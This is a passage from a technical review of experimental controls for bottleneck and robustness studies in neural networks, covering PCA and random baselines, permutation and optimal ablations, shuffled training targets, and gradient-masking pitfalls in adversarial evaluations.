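In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, PCA had almost no advantage over a random projection. The paper fine-tuned three networks on their tasks, froze them, and trained a linear readout on a PCA, random, or learned projection of their last features. The learned projection was trained together with the readout. The table gives clean accuracy in percent at the narrowest width for each network.

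| Network and task | Full width | Width tested | Random | PCA | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 image classes | 82.40 | 128 | 80.19 | 81.21 | 80.51 |
| ViT-B/16, 100 image classes | 94.02 | 64 | 93.28 | 93.98 | 93.42 |
| BERT, 3 classes of sentence pair | 83.74 | 64 | 83.64 | 83.70 | 83.98 |

Across all 12 combinations of network and width, the three projections were never much more than a point apart, and PCA was the best of them in eight. The learned projection could in principle have learned PCA's directions, so where it scored lower, its training must be the cause. The paper suggests overfitting. Training lasted only three to five epochs, so it may also have been too short. Every result comes from one random seed, and differences this small might not appear with another.

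PCA used no labels in this experiment, but the networks did. Fine-tuning for classification tends to push the classes apart and pull together the examples within each class, so differences between classes account for a large share of the variance. Because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, it depends indirectly on the labels. The paper similarly argues that the signal separating the classes is so much larger than the rest that the exact choice of directions hardly matters. A tie between PCA and a learned bottleneck on such features therefore means that the earlier layers had already selected the information that separates the classes, not that labels were unimportant.

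The robot study differs in this respect, because DINOv2 trains without labels. Its projection also removes more, going from 6,144 numbers to 64, a 96-fold reduction, while the largest reduction here is 16-fold. On ResNet-50, PCA's lead over the random projection grows from 0.1 points at a width of 1,024 to 1.0 at 128, so it might well be larger at 16, a width not included in the paper. For BERT, even 64 numbers are more than enough, because a linear readout needs only two directions to separate three classes.

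### Two numbers per detector

Pereira and colleagues compared PCA directly with a projection that uses labels. Their six frozen fake-image detectors together produce 9,984 features per image but only 12 prediction values, two per detector. To test whether the features helped only because there were more of them, Pereira and colleagues reduced each detector's features to two numbers, the same as its number of prediction values.

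The researchers reduced each detector's features to two numbers in two ways. For the label-fitted version, they used logistic regression to find the direction that best separates real images from fake ones, removed that direction from the features, and fitted a second direction to what was left. For the PCA version, they kept the two directions of greatest variance in each detector's features. In both versions, a new logistic regression combined the 12 numbers from all the detectors.

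The table gives AUROC, the probability that the system scores a random fake image higher than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. In the standard split, about two thirds of the test images also appear in the data used to fit or tune the readout. The other column shows performance under distribution shift. Pereira and colleagues held out one image generator at a time, fitted everything except the detectors on data from the other seven, and averaged the results.

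| Input to the readout | Numbers per image | Standard split | Held-out generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 9,984 | 0.966 | 0.898 |
| Label-fitted values | 12 | 0.958 | 0.880 |
| PCA values | 12 | 0.740 | 0.730 |
| Detectors' predictions | 12 | 0.843 | 0.727 |

On the standard split, the twelve values fitted to labels do nearly as well as all the features, so the narrow bottleneck doesn't explain why the PCA values do worse than the detectors' own predictions.

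The same pattern holds on held-out generators but is weaker. The label-fitted values score 0.078 lower than on the standard split and the PCA values only 0.010 lower, so the advantage from labels shrinks from 0.218 to 0.150. Part of the 0.218 advantage may come from label-fitted directions that suit the particular images shared between fitting and testing. But the training data also differ between the two settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this overlap. The PCA values now score the same as the predictions in the table, although the predictions row uses one fixed method of combining them. The best of the 22 prediction-based methods for each generator, chosen after seeing the results, averaged 0.817.

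PCA did worst with two components per detector, the width that matches the learned bottleneck. With one, two, four and eight components, it scored 0.772, 0.730, 0.795 and 0.828 on held-out generators, and it also dipped at two on the standard split. A readout can ignore an extra input, so a second component shouldn't hurt on the data used for fitting. It can hurt on new generators if its relation to the label changes there, which may be what happened. Testing only the matched width would have overstated PCA's weakness, but even eight components per detector, 48 numbers in all, scored below the 0.880 reached with the 12 label-fitted numbers.

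How much better label-fitted values do than PCA values depends on the detectors. In a second group of four detectors, which shared an architecture but had different training data, eight label-fitted values scored 0.872 on held-out generators and eight PCA values scored 0.831, a difference of only 0.041. The same experiment with a different set of detectors could therefore have made PCA look like a strong baseline.

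For the four-detector group, an appendix to the study lists an AUROC of 0.969 for random projections and 0.941 for PCA. These figures are not a fair comparison of random and PCA directions, because the methods also differed in width and readout. The random projections passed 256 numbers to a trained neural network, while PCA passed 64 numbers to logistic regression.

### What a win over PCA is worth

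If the learned bottleneck beats a PCA baseline of the same width, on the same frozen features and with an equally well-tuned readout, something other than variance must have determined what it keeps. This is good evidence if the researcher claims only that the bottleneck's content reflects the task, because task-relevant selection usually means selecting by labels.

Beating PCA is weak evidence for more specific claims, such as that B learned something unusual because of a special loss or architecture. In the earlier example where brightness varied more than shape, PCA scored at chance and the label-aligned axis reached 98%. A sophisticated bottleneck would beat PCA by 48 points in that example, but so would the simplest method with access to labels.

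The next control is therefore a supervised linear baseline, a linear projection of B's width that the researcher fits to the same features with the same labels. If *L* is this baseline, then

$$R_B - R_{PCA} = (R_L - R_{PCA}) + (R_B - R_L).$$

The first bracket is what labels add to a linear projection, and only the second is specific to B. For the six detectors, Pereira and colleagues found that the first bracket alone was 0.150 on held-out generators. A smaller lead, such as the 5.1% advantage over PCA in an experiment on agents with a self-model, could come entirely from the first bracket.

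One way to build the baseline is linear discriminant analysis, which maximises Fisher's criterion. It gives at most one direction fewer than there are classes, so with ten classes it can't fill a 16-dimensional bottleneck. Pereira and colleagues avoid this limit by fitting one direction, removing it and fitting the next. A third option is to train a linear projection and a readout together on the frozen features, as *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution* did.

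With few classes, though, a supervised linear projection may not restrict a linear readout. The predicted class depends only on differences between the class scores, and with ten classes these differences involve at most nine directions. A projection to 16 numbers followed by a linear readout can therefore reproduce any full-width linear readout. If training reaches the same solution, the baseline will behave like network A, with and without noise. B's lead over the baseline will then equal its lead over A, and must come from something a linear map of A's features can't provide, such as nonlinearity or different earlier layers. The baseline tests compression with labels only when its width is below nine.

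Supervised baselines can also overfit in a way that PCA can't. The final readout for the six detectors has only 13 parameters, but the two directions per detector add about 20,000 more fitted weights. As Pereira and colleagues point out, equal input width doesn't mean equal learned capacity. With little data, the label-fitted values will separate the training examples too well, and a readout fitted to the same examples will rely on them too much. Fitting the directions on one half of the training data and the readout on the other half avoids this. The results can also be sensitive to duplicate training images. When Pereira and colleagues removed them, the PCA values on held-out generators went from 0.003 above the predictions to 0.032 below, though the confidence interval still just included zero.

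### Narrowing after training and narrowing during training

All the controls so far compress existing features, whereas B usually trains with its bottleneck in place. In *Joint Analysis of Latent Dimensionality and Frame Rate in Continuous Audio Encoders*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a way to compare the two approaches. They trained 16 audio encoders with the same recipe, using four widths and four frame rates (output vectors per second of sound). They tested the frozen encoders on speech recognition and speaker identification. Afterwards they ran PCA on each encoder's output and kept only the leading half of the components.

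The table compares a 1,024-wide encoder cut to 512 components with an encoder trained at a width of 512. Lower is better for word error, the percentage of words the recogniser gets wrong, and higher is better for speaker accuracy.

| Frames per second | Word error, 1,024 | Word error, cut to 512 | Word error, trained at 512 | Speaker accuracy, cut to 512 | Speaker accuracy, trained at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
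| 25 | 3.91 | 3.93 | 3.89 | 25.2 | 26.1 |
| 12.5 | 4.22 | 4.19 | 3.83 | 23.0 | 36.3 |
| 6.25 | 4.58 | 4.56 | 4.37 | 26.4 | 30.5 |
| 3.125 | 7.62 | 7.53 | 7.66 | 21.5 | 23.4 |

Removing half of the wide encoders' components with PCA barely changed their word error, so those components were unnecessary for this recogniser. The reduced encoders still performed differently from encoders trained at the narrower width. At 12.5 frames per second, word error was 4.19% for the reduced encoder and 3.83% for the one trained at 512 dimensions. Speaker accuracy was 13 points higher for the narrow encoder at that frame rate, and also higher at the other three.

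The word error results provide limited evidence. The choice of test sentences makes them uncertain by about 0.2 points either way, so only the difference at 12.5 frames per second is clear. At the lowest rate, the cut encoder did slightly better. The results seem to come from one training run per setting. The 1,024-wide encoder at 12.5 frames per second is unusually poor at identifying speakers, and a single odd run could account for both of the largest differences.

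Jung and colleagues also kept the readouts fixed after PCA, which matters much more for the narrower encoders. At 12.5 frames per second, cutting the 512-wide encoder's output to 256 components raised its word error from 3.83% to 30.48%, while an encoder trained at a width of 256 had an error of 3.77%. The decoder that turns the encoder's output back into sound coped well with the same cut, so 256 components may be enough to carry the speech. The recogniser may have relied on directions that PCA removed, and retraining it might recover most of the lost accuracy.

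Retraining the readout would also clarify the comparison at 1,024. If a new readout on the 512 components brought the error down to about 3.8%, the original readout would be the cause of the extra error. If the error stayed near 4.2%, the encoder trained at 512 must have organised its information more usefully. Jung and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but say that establishing it would take controlled training experiments.

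For a robustness experiment, this means that PCA on network A's features differs from B in two respects. B may keep different directions, and its earlier layers trained with a bottleneck after them. Adding a second PCA control on the output of B's own earlier layers separates the two. Writing PCA(A) and PCA(B) for the two controls,

$$R_B - R_{PCA(A)} = (R_{PCA(B)} - R_{PCA(A)}) + (R_B - R_{PCA(B)}).$$

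The first bracket estimates how training with the bottleneck affected the earlier layers, and the second estimates how much B gains from using its own directions.

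## Permutation and noise ablations

Unlike the random and PCA controls, a permutation or noise ablation keeps the trained readout and gives it the wrong bottleneck values. Different ways of choosing the wrong values can cause very different losses in the same network.

### Six kinds of wrong values

Suppose a bottleneck has three units, and four test images produce these values:

| Image | Label | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
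|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | Cat | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | Dog | −4 | −2 | 11 |
| 4 | Dog | −6 | −3 | 10 |

Unit 2 is always half of unit 1, and unit 3 stays close to 10. The next table shows what the readout might receive for image 1 under each ablation.

| Ablation | Values for image 1 | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap whole vectors | (−6, −3, 10) | Real vectors | The match between vector and image |
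| Shuffle each unit separately | (−4, 3, 10) | Each unit's own set of values | The match, and the relations between units |
| Shuffle within the vector | (9, 4, 2) | The three numbers of each image | Which unit has which number |
| Matched Gaussian noise | (2.3, −3.1, 10.4) | Each unit's mean and variance | The match, the relations, and the shape of the distribution |
| Zeros | (0, 0, 0) | Nothing | Everything, including the usual scale |
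| Mean | (0, 0, 10) | Each unit's average | All variation between images |

Swapping whole vectors is the mildest of these ablations because the readout receives values it could receive in normal use. Shuffling each unit separately pairs a negative unit 1 with a positive unit 2, a combination that no real image produces. Independent Gaussian noise creates the same combination. Matching the covariance between units as well would prevent this, but the noise would still often put unit 1 near zero, in the gap between cats and dogs.

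The two constants differ mainly in unit 3. Zero is 14 standard deviations below that unit's mean, so a readout that has only received values near 10 there may respond arbitrarily. The mean vector avoids this, though it also falls in the gap between the classes.

### Blind replacement

An ablation is blind if the researcher chooses the replacement without regard to the input or the right answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the term "total ablation" for a replacement that is statistically independent of the input, such as zeros, the mean, pure noise or the vector of a randomly chosen image. Adding noise to the existing values is not total ablation, because part of the original signal remains.

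Shuffling within a vector also preserves some information about the class. In the example, the three values add up to 15 and 19 for the cats and to 5 and 1 for the dogs, and reordering them doesn't change those sums. A readout with equal weights on all three units would therefore give the same output after shuffling. If accuracy survives this ablation, the readout may still depend entirely on the bottleneck.

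The choice of donor image can also break blindness. If every image receives the vector of another image with the same label, and the readout has no other input, accuracy doesn't change, because the readout gets the same vectors paired with the same labels in a different order. If the donor always has a different label, accuracy falls below chance. For example, a readout that is 90% accurate on ten classes and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones is correct only when it assigns the donor's vector the original image's label. The probability of that is 0.1 × 1/9, or about 1%, compared with 10% for a blind swap with ten equally common classes.

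Chance accuracy can differ between ablations. If 80% of images are cats and the readout predicts cats 80% of the time, a blind swap leaves accuracy at 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A constant replacement makes the readout give the same answer every time, so accuracy is either 80% or 20%. A drop from 90% to 68% under a swap would therefore be a drop to chance, although it might look like a partial loss.

### Why a collapse is weak evidence

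Swapping vectors also ruins a readout that depends on a random projection, which was never trained to select information. A collapse therefore shows that the readout depends on the match between the bottleneck's values and the input, but not that this match makes the network robust. The same limit applies to the collapse of confidence in Phua's self-model experiment.

Comparing the sizes of the two collapses doesn't help. If *A<sub>B</sub>*(*s*) and *A<sub>C</sub>*(*s*) are the accuracies of the learned network and its control at noise level *s*, and *c* is chance, then the difference between their losses is

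$$\big(A_B(s) - c\big) - \big(A_C(s) - c\big) = A_B(s) - A_C(s).$$

When the bottleneck is the only path, a blind ablation shows that the experiment works as intended but doesn't help identify the source of the gain. For that question, the researcher still has only the original robustness comparison.

### Crossing the ablation with noise

An ablation is more informative when the readout has a second input that bypasses the bottleneck. The researcher trains a matched control with the same second path, tests both networks with and without noise, and repeats each test with bottleneck vectors swapped between inputs. The swapped vectors should come from inputs with the same noise level. Otherwise, a noisy image would receive a clean image's vector, and the ablation would change the amount of noise as well as the content.

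The following invented results use a random control wide enough to match the learned network's clean accuracy. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Bottleneck | Noise | Intact | Swapped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Learned | Strong | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Random | None | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Random | Strong | 66 | 48 | 18 |

Noise increases the performance drop from swapping by 10 points in the learned network and not at all in the random one. Under strong noise, the learned network leads the random one by 9 points before the swap and trails it by 3 afterward. This suggests that its advantage depends on the learned content. If it had still led by 9 points after the swap, the advantage would have come from something else, such as a second path that became more robust during training.

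This design comes closer to answering the question than a single ablation because it measures robustness with and without the content in both networks. However, a loss of 30 points can arise both because the readout has lost useful information and because it has received false information about another image. Noise makes the second path less reliable, so a wrong vector will also cause more errors in a readout that relies more on the bottleneck under noise.

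### The extrapolation objection

Wrong values can also force a readout to extrapolate, as in the earlier example of shuffling pregnancy status. Hooker and Mentch show how this creates false importance in a simple simulation. The outcome depends only on a variable *x*₁ and a little noise, but a second variable *x*₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁. They trained random forests on 200 points and then shuffled *x*₂. Many of the shuffled points combined a high *x*₁ with a low *x*₂, or the reverse, and the training data contained almost no such points. The forests' predictions there depended on both variables, so shuffling *x*₂ increased the error even though *x*₂ has no effect on the outcome.

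When neural networks were trained on similar data, their predictions varied much more from one network to the next far from the training points. This variation can also make an irrelevant variable look important.

The distortion requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model. With independent inputs, the forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the variables correctly. Linear models kept the correct ranking even at a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch prove that, in such models, shuffling a variable measures its squared coefficient regardless of correlation. A linear readout is therefore less prone to this distortion than a deep one.

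The problem also appears in real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables with a random forest. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values and reused the trained model, but quite unimportant when they retrained the model on the shuffled values.

Whether the objection applies to a bottleneck depends on the ablation and the network. If the bottleneck is the readout's only input, swapping whole vectors between examples involves no extrapolation, because the readout still receives real bottleneck vectors. The objection does apply to replacing the vector with zeros, the mean or noise, and to shuffling units separately. It also applies to whole-vector swaps in the crossed design above, because a second path also feeds the readout.

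### Restricted shuffling

One reply to the objection is to shuffle only the part of the bottleneck's values that the readout's other inputs can't predict. The researcher predicts each value from those inputs, shuffles the prediction errors between images, and adds them back to the predictions. The new values then roughly agree with the other inputs.

Borgonovo and colleagues point out that even this can create impossible values. If a variable ranges from 0 to 1, adding a large positive error to a prediction near 1 gives a value above 1. Their method converts each variable's ranks to the matching values of a standard Gaussian, shuffles the errors on that scale, and converts the results back, which keeps every value within the observed range. They prove that the new data follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the features, which roughly means that the converted variables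 are jointly Gaussian. Bottleneck values that form a separate cluster for each class may not meet that condition.

Restricted shuffling is also narrower than ordinary shuffling, because it measures only the information that the bottleneck has and the second path lacks. Suppose a readout is linear and its two inputs are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.95. The part of the first input that the second can't predict has 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of the first input's variance. By Hooker and Mentch's formulas for linear models, restricted shuffling gives an importance about a tenth as large as ordinary shuffling. A small loss could mean that the readout hardly uses the bottleneck, or that it uses it heavily for information that is also available in the second path.

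### Missing and misleading information

Li and Janson's reply keeps the ablation blind but looks for the least misleading replacement. They divide the harm from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of false or inconsistent information. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's values with the single constant *a* that minimises

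$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big),$$

where *M*(*X*) is the intact model's output, *M*(*X*, *a*) is the output with the component fixed at *a*, and the loss 𝓛 measures how much the two differ. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the component's mean, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

No blind replacement can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement that is independent of the input has an expected loss equal to the average over the constants it might produce, and the best constant can't be worse than that average. Because all blind replacements delete the same information, any loss above that of the best constant comes from spoofing.

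Spoofing can be large even when it doesn't show up in accuracy. Suppose the bottleneck is the only input to a readout for ten equally common classes, and the readout always gives 90% probability to one class and divides the rest equally. After a blind swap, accuracy is 10% and the average cross-entropy, a loss that punishes confident mistakes, is about 4.06. Replacing the bottleneck with a constant that makes the readout give each class 10% probability also yields 10% accuracy, but a cross-entropy of only 2.30.

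Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with other ablation methods in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated its attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from replacing the component's output with zeros, 33.0% of the loss from using its mean output, and 17.7% of the loss from using its output on another sentence. Spoofing therefore accounted for over 80% of the loss from using the median component's output on another sentence.

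They also compared each method with a reference that takes the component's values from the same sentence with different names. This reference isn't blind, because it keeps most of the sentence, but it rarely causes conflicts with the other components. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to the reference's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for swapping, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zeros.

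These components had many others working alongside them, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a bottleneck. But spoofing on that scale could reverse the conclusion from the crossed design. Suppose that under strong noise, the best constant leaves 63% accuracy in the learned network and 56% in the random one:

| Bottleneck, strong noise | Intact | Best constant | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
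| Learned | 75 | 63 | 45 |
| Random | 66 | 56 | 48 |

The learned network now keeps 7 of its 9 points of advantage without any information from its bottleneck. Most of the advantage must therefore come from elsewhere in the network, and the reversal after the swap occurred because false information harmed the learned network more. A researcher who ran only the swap would have wrongly attributed most of the advantage to the bottleneck.

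The best constant depends on the other inputs, and noise changes those. The researcher should therefore fit a separate constant at each noise level, using images outside the test set. As Li and Janson acknowledge, optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely, because every constant may still convey some information to the rest of the network.

### Random damage of the same size

When an ablation removes only part of a representation, the natural control is to remove another part of the same size. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper et al., 2026) used this control in an experiment on recovery from an internal disturbance. The experiment measured something close to robustness, though it did not involve a bottleneck.

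Researchers asked the language model Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday subjects while they steered it towards an unrelated topic by adding a fixed direction to its activations at every word. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, the model explicitly started again and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. To find candidate causes, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activations as a combination of many mostly inactive features, called latents. They selected 26 latents by comparing responses paired with the right prompts and with the wrong ones. Setting these latents to zero lowered the self-correction rate to 2.8%.

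If the responses were independent, the 95% interval for this drop would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The responses come from only 38 prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

To check that the fall was specific to these latents, McKenzie and colleagues drew three random sets of 26 latents that activate about as often and as strongly, and reran the same prompts with the same random seeds. With the random latents set to zero, the self-correction rate was 4.2%, a rise that was not statistically significant. Most latents are inactive most of the time, and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing, so unmatched random latents would have been too easy a control. The quality of first attempts changed by similar amounts under both ablations, which is evidence that general disruption did not cause the fall.

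With only three random sets, however, the chosen set would have the lowest rate of the four a quarter of the time by chance alone. The result did hold on 20 new prompts, where self-correction fell by 30–45% from a baseline of 5.0%. On those prompts, ablating only the latents that were more active in off-topic text had about the same effect as ablating only those that were less active. McKenzie and colleagues had not predicted this and don't claim to have found a clear mechanism.

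In a similar test on a 16-unit bottleneck, a researcher might choose four units that they believe carry the robust content and set each to its best constant. The other 12 units provide 495 possible sets of four for comparison, and the researcher can choose those with similar variance. Testing many sets takes little compute because it requires no retraining. If the ablation covers the whole bottleneck, no units remain for this comparison.

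### When a random null is too easy

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) used random numbers as a control in an experiment on decodability, not robustness. Steier tested how much a model's representation of a molecule contains beyond the molecule's composition. Six numbers describe the composition: the fractions of five elements and the total number of atoms. Steier used linear regression to remove from the representations of 2,000 molecules everything these numbers could predict, then used another regression to predict an electronic property from what was left. In one model, the share of the property's variance explained by the regression fell from 0.949 to 0.533.

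Steier then replaced the six composition numbers with six random ones per molecule. Across models, the real results were between 163 and 438 standard deviations below the random ones. This control is weak because six columns of random numbers fitted to 2,000 molecules predict only about 0.3% of the representation's variance by chance. Removing them changes almost nothing, and the results vary so little between draws that almost any real effect would be a huge number of standard deviations away.

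Permuting the real composition values between molecules would be a harder test, because it would keep their distribution and their relations to one another, including that the fractions add up to one. It would rule out these properties alone as the cause of the fall. With linear removal and 2,000 molecules, though, removing the permuted values would probably also change the representation very little, because they too would be unrelated to it. A much harder test would remove directions that have little to do with composition but hold as much of the representation's variance as composition predicts.

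*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes a property, such as part of speech, from the representations of the language model BERT and measures how this affects the model's behaviour. It found that how well a classifier could decode a property was not correlated with how much the task depended on it. A bottleneck can therefore contain information that the readout doesn't use.

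A removal experiment like this needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. A fairer control would also match the variance removed. Suppose a property occupies 10 of 768 directions, and those 10 hold 20% of the variance. Ten random directions would hold only 1.3% on average, so removing them would probably do less damage even if the property were irrelevant to the task.

Linear removal may also leave information that nonlinear methods can recover. After Steier linearly removed composition from one model's representation, linear regression could no longer predict the average mass of a molecule's atoms, which depends only on composition. A nonlinear method based on decision trees still explained 95% of the variance in average mass. If a nonlinear readout performs as well after a property is linearly removed from a bottleneck, it may still be using that property.

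### Shuffling before training

The ablations so far act on a trained network, so they can't show whether the learned content helped produce the gain during training. A researcher can test this by shuffling the information that guides training and then training a new network.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) used a permutation ablation to test methods that remove some of a network's weights before training. Each method produces a mask, a list of the weights to remove. Shuffling the mask within each layer keeps the number of weights removed per layer but randomizes which ones are removed. Networks with shuffled masks were at least as accurate as those with the original masks. Shuffling reduced accuracy for a method that removes the smallest weights after training. The experiment did not measure robustness.

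The methods did beat completely random pruning, but the shuffled masks show that the gain came from how the methods distributed capacity (the number of weights) across layers, not from the specific connections they selected. A researcher who had compared them only with random pruning might have concluded that they identified the right weights.

The closest examples for robustness come from networks trained to resemble a brain. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice to 5,100 images. They trained a model to predict these responses, which removed much of the noise, and calculated how similar the predicted responses were for each pair of images. They then trained an image classifier on its usual task with an extra loss term that pushed the similarities between its responses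 to images towards those of the mice.

On greyscale CIFAR-10 images with the strongest Gaussian noise, this network was about 50% accurate, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one. Li and colleagues also trained networks on a shuffled version of the similarity matrix and on similarities taken from another image classifier. Both improved robustness somewhat, but less than the mouse similarities did. The results are averages over five random seeds.

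The shuffled matrix controls for a side effect of training, which test-time ablations cannot do. The control network has the same architecture and the same form of extra loss, but its targets no longer match the images. It was still more robust than the ordinary network, so part of the 30-point gain does not require the correct similarities. The rest does, which is evidence that learned content contributed to the gain.

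The type of shuffle could affect how large each part appears. Reassigning the images, so that each row moves with its matching column, produces a similarity matrix that some set of responses could have, but shuffling individual entries may not. If images 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do images 2 and 3, then images 1 and 3 must have a similarity of at least 0.62. Shuffled entries might require −0.9, which no network could match. The control would then differ from the original in how well a network can fit it, as well as in its content. Li and colleagues' description of a "shuffled" matrix fits either procedure.

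In a related experiment, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) shuffled neural data instead of a similarity matrix. Their paper, *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, used recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Two small networks transformed the classifier's early features and the neural responses to the same image, and an extra loss rewarded correlation between the two outputs. For the control, Pirlot and colleagues randomly reassigned the responses to different images, which preserved each neuron's distribution of firing rates. Networks trained with the real data were more accurate than ordinary ones and more robust to moderately strong adversarial attacks.

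Any extra loss might have produced those gains, so the important comparison is between the real and the permuted data. It should cover both robustness and clean accuracy, because matching images to the correct responses could affect only one of them.

The classifier may have learned something useful even from the permuted data. There were only 956 images, so the small networks, with three layers of 1,024 units each, may have been large enough to learn an arbitrary pairing of images and responses. Learning this pairing would encourage the classifier's early features to distinguish the images from one another. Any benefit that remains after permutation may therefore come partly from what the classifier learned, and not just from having an extra loss.

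A bottleneck that trains only on class labels has no separate target to shuffle. A researcher can instead freeze the layers before it and train the bottleneck and a temporary readout on shuffled labels. The researcher then freezes the bottleneck and fits a new readout to the true labels. This control has the same width and training procedure as a bottleneck trained on the true labels, but gets no useful information from them. It could do worse than a random projection, because fitting shuffled labels rewards memorising individual images. Comparing the two controls would show whether training on shuffled labels had damaged the bottleneck.

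## Evidence that compression alone changes robustness

The best argument that compression alone can make a network more robust is geometric. Training does little to determine how a network responds in directions where the data hardly vary. Each of those directions gives an attacker another way to change the output, and removing it should not reduce clean accuracy. *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Carbone, Sanguinetti and Bortolussi, 2021) bases a defence on this idea.

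Several experiments have found large gains in robustness from compression, but most compare a compressed network only with an uncompressed one. Some of the largest gains were measured with attacks that failed for other reasons.

### A low-rank loss and a low-rank layer

The gains that are hardest to dismiss come from *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, because some of them appear under random noise, where a failed attack can't be the cause. The paper adds a side branch to a layer during training. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the layer's output for image *i*, the branch adds the loss

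$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|W^{\mathsf T}(a_i+b)-(a_i+b)\right\|^2,$$

where *b* is a learned shift and *W* is a learned square matrix whose rank can't exceed a set limit. The loss is small only if a low-rank map can reproduce the layer's output, which pushes that output into a few directions. The network could also reduce the loss by shrinking its activations towards zero, so a second term keeps their length close to 1. At test time the branch is gone, and the network has no narrow layer at all.

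The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks trained only on clean images and tested on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise added to a random share of the pixels.

| Pixels with noise | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, low-rank | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 94.9 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| 40% | 57.7 | 75.1 | 69.7 | 75.1 |
| 60% | 27.3 | 33.0 | 26.1 | 34.2 |
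| 80% | 13.0 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 15.8 |

Clean accuracy is almost equal within each pair, so it can't explain the differences. The gain at 40% is 17 points for ResNet-18 but only 5 for ResNet-50.

These results don't show that low rank alone is enough, because the networks also learned which directions to keep and trained with two extra loss terms. The paper includes one control for this, a network with a linear layer of the same rank limit in the same position, trained without the extra loss terms. For ResNet-18, the perturbation needed to misclassify half of the images was about twice as large for the network trained with the extra loss terms as for the ordinary network or the control. The rank limit alone therefore didn't improve robustness, and sometimes reduced it.

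But the cap may have caused little compression. The paper set it at rank 100 for this layer, while the ordinary network's output already had an effective rank of about 10, and the extra loss pushed the low-rank network's rank far below 100. The control therefore matches the low-rank network on the maximum number of directions but not on the number it uses. A built-in layer of rank 10 or less would have been a harder test. The paper attributes the result to the built-in layer blocking useful gradients early in training, which would also make that layer a poor control for compression.

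The paper reports that taking a low-rank projection of an ordinary network's activations after training did not make it more robust either, which suggests that the gain depends on what the network does during training.

### Attacks that fail because gradients are hidden

The same paper reports much larger gains against adversarial attacks. In the next table, a direct attack follows the gradients of the network under attack, and a transferred attack uses images computed on the ordinary network. The network is a ResNet-50, and all attacks take 20 steps. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

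| Limit | Ordinary, direct | Low-rank, direct | Low-rank, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.0 | 78.5 | 56.8 |
| 10/255 | 21.8 | 78.1 | 47.5 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 77.0 | 28.0 |
| 20/255 | 4.5 | 76.6 | 20.6 |

The direct attack on the low-rank network is much weaker than the transfer attack, though it should be stronger because it uses that network's own gradients. An attacker with full access could submit the transferred images, so the network's real accuracy at 20/255 is at most 20.6%, not 76.6%, and the apparent gain of 72 points shrinks to at most 16. Accuracy under the direct attack also barely changes as the limit grows from 8/255 to 20/255, another sign that the attack isn't finding the damaging inputs.

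The ResNet-18 results look more credible. At 8/255, accuracy is 31.3% under the direct attack and 60.8% under the transferred one, which is the usual order. The gain over the ordinary network under direct attack is only 4.6 points, and even that is doubtful because the attack was weak. It left the ordinary ResNet-18 with 26.7% accuracy, whereas *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 attack steps under the same limit reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0.07%.

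Gradients can vanish without any change in robustness. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by 1,000 doesn't change any image's label, so every damaging input still exists. But if the correct class led by 0.5, it now leads by 500, and the probability of the wrong class is about e<sup>−500</sup>, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is then also zero, and an attack that follows it doesn't move. An attack that follows the gradient of the difference between two scores is unaffected, because the multiplication doesn't change that gradient's direction.

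Korshunova and colleagues changed the loss in this way in their strongest test of information-bottleneck models. They ran three attacks in sequence, the first using cross-entropy and the other two using differences between class scores, with up to 200 steps and ten random starts. The cross-entropy surface of their best bottleneck network was nearly flat around a test image, which explains why the ordinary attack was less effective against it.

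Their plain networks show most clearly that a weak attack can produce a high robustness score for a network with neither a defence nor a bottleneck. Under a standard 20-step attack, some of these networks scored above 45.8%, the published figure for a network trained specifically on adversarial examples. Under the stronger attack sequence, all of them fell to zero. Korshunova and colleagues also point out that a bottleneck loss never penalises mistakes on perturbed images, so training can leave the network's decision boundaries close to the data.

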